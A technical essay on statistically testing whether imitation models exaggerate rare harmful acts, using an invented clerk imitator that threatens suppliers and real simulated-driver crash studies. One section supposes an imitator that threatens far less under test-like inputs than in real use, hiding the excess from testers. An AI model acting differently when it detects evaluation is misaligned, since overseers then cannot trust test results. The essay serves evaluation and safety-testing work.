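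Cells that are too coarse make the imitator look better than it is. At q = 0.5, A also includes refund requests, which the imitator and the clerks both make in 40% of disputes. Suppose the clerks ask for a partial refund in 35% and a full refund in 5%, while the imitator asks for each in 20%. Refund requests show no excess as a single cell, but an excess of 15 percentage points when split into partial and full refunds. Merging cells lets a surplus in one cancel a shortfall in another, so the excess computed from cells is never more than the true excess. We can therefore reject an imitator if the computed excess is large, but we can accept one with a small computed excess only if the cells are fine enough.

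One way to test a cell is to mix clerks' replies with the imitator's and ask a colleague to guess which are which. If she does better than chance, the cell may contain a hidden difference between them, though it could be a harmless one of style. The test needs a few dozen human replies, so it is practical only for common cells.

### Novel situations and an imitator that behaves well under test

Testers can find an overestimate only by running the imitator in the situation where it occurs. This is a serious limitation because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, imitators are most likely to overestimate in situations unlike their training data. Recorded situations are a poor source of such cases. If one in 1,000 is new, 300 draws from the pool have a 74% chance of including none. The company should at least leave the test disputes out of the training data, because an imitator may reproduce the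 clerks' habits faithfully only on letters it was trained on.

It can also write new situations, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through a delivery. The search works as before within each situation, and clerks can answer the same situation too. But nobody knows how often such a situation will arise, so it has no importance weight. The company can report the excess for each invented situation but can't average these figures into a rate for real use.

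The search also assumes that the imitator behaves the same way in the test as at work. An imitator gives the same probabilities for the same text under the same settings, so its behaviour can change only if the input differs. Invented supplier names or a long run of disputes in one session could make the test input differ from real work. Suppose the imitator threatens suppliers in 10% of real disputes but in 1% of disputes that look like tests, the same rate as the clerks. The measured excess would then be zero.

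Using recorded situations word for word removes most of these clues. The company can also have the imitator draft replies to live disputes, without sending them, and count the threats. In 300 live disputes it would find about 30 threats, where the test predicted 3. This doesn't help if the change depends on something that hasn't happened yet, such as a date or a new kind of order. Those cases count toward δ, the share of use that the pool doesn't cover.

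### An imitator that asks for help

One could also build an imitator that avoids overestimates, rather than testing for them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda) describes such an imitator. It considers many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes the demonstrator. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator.

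Suppose three models of a clerk in a dispute remain:

| | Polite query | Refund request | Threat | Ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 40% | 10% | |
| Second model | 59% | 40% | 1% | |
| Third model | 55% | 43% | 2% | |
| Imitator | 50% | 40% | 1% | 9% |

If the second model is the true one, the imitator's own probability for each reply can't exceed the clerks'. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses these probabilities would fill its top tenth with threats, which have 1% of the probability, and refund requests, which fill the other 9%. A tenth of its replies would then be threats, whereas the original quantilizer sent only threats. A tenth is ten times the clerks' rate, the most a perfect imitator would allow.

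Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an agent whose KL divergence from a cautious imitator is limited. As long as the true model is in the set of models the imitator uses, any policy within the KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people it imitates. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in this set at every step. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes that probability at least 99%.

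The imitator asks less often as it learns. The expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over an unlimited time, is at most

K α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where K is the number of possible actions. In a toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency, choosing among half a million models with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so it asked in roughly 4% of those cases. The theorem predicts nothing like this. If every model starts with the same weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps.

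A further theorem shows that if a bad event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, provided the true model stays in the set and the world doesn't react to who made each decision. The protection grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With the toy example's numbers, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is smaller than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorem shows that such protection is possible in principle, but the bound is too weak to be useful to a purchasing department.

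In practice, nobody can compute this imitator for realistic classes of models. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among its models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. Cohen and colleagues had no way to test the idea with a language model. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

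The company might train five imitators of the clerks and take the lowest probability for each reply. If all five started from the same language model and overestimate the probability of threats in the same way, the lowest value may still be close to 10%. An ensemble therefore has to pass the same check as a single imitator. Asking the clerks for help could still reduce the harm, especially in novel situations where the five disagree, but this requires clerks to remain available.

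### Fixing the rules before collecting

The company should write down the utility score, the definition of A and the list of cells before any clerk answers a test dispute. Otherwise someone may spoil the result by deciding, after seeing the replies, that a borderline letter was not really a threat, or by trying several groupings of replies until one passes.

The company also needs separate data for designing the test and for estimating the rates. Suppose there are 20 kinds of threat, and clerks and the imitator each make every kind in 1% of disputes. In clerks' responses to 100 pilot disputes, each kind has a 37% chance of not appearing, so about seven kinds will be missing. The company may reasonably single these out for closer study. But if it reuses the pilot data to estimate the rates, it will conclude that clerks never make these threats and count about 7% of the imitator's probability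 as excess. In new responses, clerks will make each of these threats 1% of the time, the same rate as the imitator.

A similar problem arises when a company combines several rounds with different proposals. The textbook method weights each round by one over its variance, but Owen warns against using variances estimated from the data, because they tend to be correlated with the rate estimates. A round that happens to contain no threats has an estimated rate and variance of zero, so it would outweigh all the others. He suggests weighting round k by √k instead. If each round's variance is proportional to k raised to some power between −1 and 0, this is at most 12.5% worse than using the best weights.

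The company should compute an exact binomial interval for each cell and divide the permitted error among the cells. Suppose that in 300 new disputes, clerks twice threaten to withhold payment and once threaten legal action. With four cells, each upper limit gets a quarter of the 5% error.

| Cell | Imitator | Clerks, out of 300 | Upper limit for clerks | Excess, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold payment | 6% | 2 | 2.7% | 3.3 points |
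| Strike off the list | 3% | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Legal action | 0.9% | 1 | 2.1% | 0 |
| Warn other buyers | 0.1% | 0 | 1.5% | 0 |

With 95% confidence, the total excess in a dispute is at least 4.9 points before rounding. Treating all aggressive replies as one cell gave 7.1 points. Using more cells can uncover differences that one cell would hide, but each cell needs its own allowance for error.

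If the company wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear, ordinary intervals are no longer valid. When it checks a common reply at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, a perfect imitator will fail at least one check about 14% of the time. With continuous monitoring, this error rate keeps growing, as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes. A confidence sequence avoids this by using a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives methods that don't require choosing the final sample size in advance, so the company can stop early or carry on.

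*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) constructs such sequences for separate groups when earlier results influence which group to sample next. One version uses only the bounds on the values, while another adapts to their variance. The clerks' company needs the adaptive version, because an interval based only on the bounds extends 7.8 percentage points either way even for a fixed sample of 300, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 1%. A simpler option is to plan three looks at the data and give each a third of the allowed error.

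### Accepting q, raising it or rejecting the imitator

The excess mass divided by q is the largest share of the quantilizer's replies that can fall outside the guarantee relative to people. For each kind of situation, the company chooses the largest share it will tolerate, τ, before collecting data. L and U are the lower and upper confidence limits on the excess mass in that kind of situation.

1. If U/q is at most τ, accept q.
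2. If not, look for a larger q that passes and still makes the quantilizer worth having.
3. If L/q is above τ even at q = 1, reject the imitator for this kind of situation.
4. In any other case, collect more responses or leave these situations to people.

Raising q makes A larger, so the excess mass can increase too. The company therefore needs cells and human data for the largest A it might use, and must divide the permitted error among all the values of q it tries.

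For disputes, L is 4.9 points. At least 49% of the quantilizer's replies could fall outside the guarantee at q = 0.1, and at least 4.9% could even at q = 1, where the quantilizer just copies the imitator. If the company tolerates only 2%, no value of q meets that limit. It has to retrain the imitator or have clerks handle disputes, although the quantilizer may still be acceptable for ordinary orders.

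Accepting an imitator takes much more data than rejecting one. Even if the imitator is perfect and the top fraction forms a single cell, the clerks' rate must be measured closely enough to rule out an excess above τq. The number of responses for each kind of situation is about

n = 2.7 × (1 − q)/(q τ²)

| q | Responses at τ = 20% | Responses at τ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 6,800 |
| 0.1 | 610 | 61,000 |
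| 0.0001 | 680,000 | 68 million |

With these numbers, a perfect imitator has only about an even chance of passing. To pass 95% of the time, it needs four times as many samples, and even more if A is divided into cells.

The rule also relies on the cost ceiling c_max. Without it, the company has to show that m ≤ r·h in every cell, which is impossible for a cell that clerks never use. The company should then remove that cell from the quantilizer's options or refer replies that fall in it to a clerk for approval.

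## Checking simulated drivers against real crash rates

The purchasing clerks are an invented example, but testers of automated vehicles have real imitators to check. They run the vehicle's software in simulated traffic, where models of human drivers control the other cars. These models have to be right about things people rarely do, such as cutting in with no room to spare, because such acts cause crashes. Unlike the clerks' employer, the testers have an outside record of how often people make mistakes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the human crash rate, three per million miles, from five years of Michigan crash data.

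A naturalistic driving model is an imitator in the sense used so far. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built one by recording how often real drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations) for each combination of speeds and distances. Their simulated drivers choose manoeuvres with the same frequencies.

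### Two different estimates

Rare-event methods can answer two questions here. One is how often the vehicle under test would crash among the simulated drivers. Let m(x) be the model's probability of a stretch of traffic x, and s(x) the proposal's. Importance sampling estimates

Σ m(x) × P(crash|x)

and corrects for the proposal with the weight m(x)/s(x). Real drivers don't appear in this formula. Whether the simulated drivers make dangerous moves as often as people do is the other question, and answering it takes real data.

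If the simulated drivers cut in dangerously a tenth as often as people do, and such moves cause all the vehicle's crashes, the estimated crash rate will be a tenth of the true rate. More simulation might shrink the estimate's relative standard error to 1%, but it wouldn't correct this bias.

Small errors in a driver model can grow into large errors in the simulated crash rate. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, give the example of an automated car following a human driver. If the simulated driver's behaviour varies slightly less than a real driver's, the distance between the cars also varies slightly less after one step. The difference accumulates over later steps, until the simulated cars collide much less often than real ones. To limit this error, they adjust the manoeuvre probabilities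 so that the long-run distribution of driving states matches the recordings.

### What 34.9 million miles contain

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, worked mainly on the first question. They used data from a University of Michigan programme in which 2,842 vehicles covered 34.9 million miles, and extracted 74,449 cases of one car cutting in front of another. In their simulations, the car behind followed a standard braking formula. They counted a near-crash if the gap shrank to a centimetre or less while the car behind was still moving.

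Plain simulation produced a near-crash in 0.056% of runs. Two importance-sampling proposals each raised this share to between 3% and 4%. One came from the cross-entropy method, and the other, designed for the study, models drivers who care too little about distance or time to collision.

Sarkar and Czarnecki report that their proposal was 33% faster than the cross-entropy one and about 10,000 times faster than plain sampling. The 10,000-fold figure can't be the reduction in runs at equal accuracy. If 4% of draws are hits, the squared relative error after n draws is at least 24/n (since 0.96/0.04 = 24), even with equal weights. For plain sampling it is about 1,800/n, so the reduction is at most about 75-fold.

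They also fitted a driver model to 80% of the recorded cut-ins and compared it with the remaining 20%. Plots of the model's quantiles against the recorded ones were close to straight lines, with correlations of 0.92 for time to collision and 0.98 for the gap. These figures mostly reflect ordinary cut-ins. If near-crashes were as common in reality as in the simulation, the full set of recorded cut-ins would contain about 42. Counting the recorded near-crashes could have exposed a large error, though it would have tested the braking formula along with the model of the driver cutting in.

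The figure of 34.9 million miles also overstates the amount of evidence. Feng and colleagues kept only fast highway driving in daylight on dry roads, which left about 14,000 lane changes. With similar filters and the same two Michigan data sets, Yan and colleagues kept about 8,200 hours of driving, or between 370,000 and 730,000 miles at the speeds they selected. At the Michigan rate, people would have one or two crashes over that distance, far too few for a model to learn how crashes happen.

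### Changing only the critical moments

A drive involves many cars over many time steps. A proposal that changes every driver's behaviour at every step multiplies all the resulting ratios into one weight, and such weights blow up as the drive gets longer. Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving most of the traffic alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a recent version:

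1. For each nearby car and each manoeuvre, multiply the driver's probability of making it by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash.
2. If all the products are zero, let every driver behave normally.
3. Otherwise, choose the car whose products have the largest sum. Draw its manoeuvre from a mixture of its normal distribution and a distribution proportional to the products.
4. Multiply the weight of the run by the manoeuvre's normal probability divided by its probability in the mixture.

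Suppose the mixture is half normal and half aimed at crashes:

| Manoeuvre | Normal probability | Chance of a crash | Probability in the mixture | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.1% | 20% | 33.4% | 0.003 |
| Brake hard | 1% | 1% | 17.2% | 0.058 |
| Anything else | 98.9% | 0 | 49.5% | 2 |

If the crash chances were exact, the aimed half would be the zero-variance proposal for this one choice. Including the normal half makes the proposal a defensive mixture, which keeps the weight from exceeding 2. A run with three critical moments has a weight of at most 2³ = 8. Changing one driver's behaviour this way at each of 200 steps would allow weights up to 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

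Yang, Sun and colleagues write the same idea as a formula in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022). They split the traffic x into the critical choices x_c and everything else. If the proposal changes only the critical choices, the probabilities of everything else cancel, and the weight is p(x_c)/s(x_c).

This works only if a few choices decide whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues support the assumption with US data from 2018, when about 91.5% of fatal injuries in traffic crashes came from crashes involving one or two vehicles. In their highway simulations, the method needed orders of magnitude less testing than plain simulation for the same accuracy. The 2026 method builds on their work and on another paper from the same line of research, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*,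 2023).

The crash chances in the table come from a surrogate, a stand-in for the vehicle under test, because testers can't see inside the real one. If the vehicle fails in a situation the surrogate would handle safely, the method won't make that situation more common. The estimate is still correct on average, but a single run may miss the failure, just as the proposal for hostile letters missed the flattering ones.

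Yang and colleagues therefore combine several surrogates and adjust the result with the kind of regression that He and Owen describe. The regression could need 10¹⁰² terms for a ten-second scene if they applied it to every step, so they apply it only to critical choices. In simulated overtaking, this made the evaluation about ten times more efficient again.

None of these improvements can correct the normal probabilities in the table, which come from the driver model.

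### Simulated crashes and real ones

Feng and colleagues compared simulated speeds and distances with recorded ones over about 20,000 kilometres of simulated driving and found very similar distributions. Human drivers would be expected to have only 0.04 crashes over that distance, so a model can match these distributions and still have a badly wrong crash rate.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated five junctions in Leeds with a model trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The model's distribution of times to collision was close to field data, with a KL divergence of 0.025, compared with 0.106 for a standard rule-based model. They ran five one-hour simulations of each junction and scaled the simulated crashes up to a year.

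| Junction | Simulated crashes in five hours | Implied crashes per year | Actual crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1,752 | 0.67 |
| d | 27 | 47,304 | 2.67 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The zeros are weak evidence, since five hours without a crash are compatible with any rate up to about 5,200 a year at 95% confidence. The single crash at junction c is stronger evidence, because at the actual rate only about one five-hour period in 2,600 would include a crash. The actual figures include only crashes that the police recorded, but unrecorded bumps are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 10,000-fold at junction d. The Leeds researchers suspect that the model had seen too few crashes in training, a weakness that also makes other imitators unreliable about rare acts.

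They got better predictions by ignoring the simulated crashes and extrapolating from near misses. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the shortest times to collision and calculated the probability of a time of zero, which is a crash. Averaging separate fits to the five simulations gave predictions within the 95% interval for the actual rate at all five junctions. A single fit to the combined data did so at only three. The intervals are wide, and so easy to fall within, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. For a junction with three crashes, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year.

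Other driving models show errors in both directions. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) finds that highway models fitted to data crash and leave the road substantially more often than rule-based ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with normally distributed randomness consistently underestimates crash risk, while a distribution with a heavier tail reproduces real crash rates without correction.

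Some researchers correct the simulated crash rate directly. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) modelled a roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Their neural network imitated normal driving well but produced too many crashes, so they added a component that detects conflicts the network is about to cause. It allows some of these conflicts and passes the rest to a second network, which moves the cars apart. The researchers chose the share to allow so that the simulation would fit real crash statistics.

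In about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in reality. The simulation had been tuned to crash records, so this agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. The comparison of near misses is more informative, provided that near misses played no part in the tuning. It uses the time between one car leaving a 1.3-metre-wide square of the roundabout and another entering it. The simulation reportedly reproduces these times accurately, along with the types and severity of crashes.

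### Rescaling human errors

Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar correction in October 2026. In Part I, they warn that a model learned from recordings may produce safety-critical events at the wrong rate because the recordings contain so few. They therefore add human errors deliberately. At each step, every simulated driver has some probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The simulated frequency of crash type k is then

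R̂_k = Σ A_ki × I_i

where the sum runs over the types of error. A_ki is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and I_i is the factor by which the researchers multiply that error's probability. An optimiser chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment. If ignoring the car ahead causes all the rear-end crashes, and the simulation has four where the records have six, the factor is 1.5.

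After calibration, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with the real rate of 3.00. Part II also reports that the mix of crash types and locations was similar to Ann Arbor's. The researchers then used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated course. They estimated that the system would have 3,010 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave it the true positions of the other vehicles, so this estimate doesn't include crashes caused by perception errors.

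A tenfold error in the driver model would hardly change the verdict on a very unsafe system, but a twofold error could decide whether a vehicle about as safe as a human driver passes.

The calibration assumes that crash rates are proportional to error probabilities. That is reasonable if one error is enough to cause a crash, but many crashes may need two, such as one driver pulling out and another failing to brake. Doubling both probabilities would then quadruple the crash rate. Suppose all crashes are of this kind and the simulated rate is 60% of the real one. The formula multiplies both error probabilities by 1.67, which raises the simulated rate to 167% of the real one. The next round multiplies them by 0.6, which returns the rate to 60%, and the rate keeps alternating between these two values.

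Smaller steps would prevent these swings. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that proportionality holds only locally, so they limit the factors and repeat the procedure, but their claim that repetition ensures convergence is too strong.

Even when the total simulated crash rate matches the real one, the rates in particular situations can be wrong. Suppose half of real rear-end crashes happen in slow queues and half at high speed, but the simulation puts 90% in queues. Multiplying the probability of inattention by the same factor everywhere corrects the total but leaves the split at 90 to 10. The simulated traffic will then have only a fifth as many high-speed crashes as real traffic, so a vehicle that has trouble only with sudden braking at high speed could seem about five times as safe as it is.

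The same repair would make the clerks' imitator worse. The imitator is about half as aggressive as the clerks overall, so making every aggressive reply 2.08 times as likely would match the totals. But it already overestimates aggression tenfold in disputes, and the repair would increase that overestimate to about 21-fold.

Crash rates also vary by location. The real rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout works out at about 195 crashes per million miles, 65 times the Michigan average. That roundabout is one of the worst in the state, but the difference shows that a statewide figure is a poor guide to the rate at any one place. The simulated course has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights, so its overall rate could match Michigan's even if the rates at its roundabouts were far too low.

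Finer comparisons can reveal some of these errors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated and real crashes across five broad categories and sixteen narrow ones, as well as by how drivers brake and where the cars hit each other. But adding categories leaves fewer crashes in each. At the Michigan rate, even 34.9 million miles would produce only about 105 crashes, an average of about two for each combination of sixteen crash types and three kinds of road.

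### What carries over to other imitators

A company can apply several of these methods to its own imitator. It can change only the few choices in an exchange that lead towards a threat, which keeps the weights small. It can also compare its imitator with people on milder acts, such as cold or impatient letters, as the driving researchers do with near misses. A large difference would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence, since the Leeds model was close to people on time to collision and still crashed far too often.

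Extrapolating from mild acts to severe ones is harder with letters than with cars. Time to collision is a continuous scale that reaches zero when a crash happens. There is no comparable measure of how close a polite letter is to a threat, and a clerk may go straight from writing polite letters to writing threats.

Errors also have different consequences. Driving tests need a rate of human mistakes that is neither too high nor too low, because simulated drivers who make too few mistakes can make a vehicle look safer than it is. For a quantilizer, only overestimates weaken the guarantee. However, a tester who makes dangerous manoeuvres more common uses weights to remove the effect from the result, but when a quantilizer makes threats ten times as common, the suppliers receive the extra threats.

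The crash record is the hardest thing to reproduce. Police and other authorities collect crash reports from an entire population, whether or not anyone is testing a driver model, but no such record exists for most rare human acts. The clerks' company could search its archive, but it would need the million or so situations that plain sampling requires, and someone would have to judge which letters count as threats.

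A smaller company would have to rely on something like complaints. With 100,000 situations a year, its clerks would send about ten aggressive replies in disputes. If suppliers reported one in five, the company would hear of about two.
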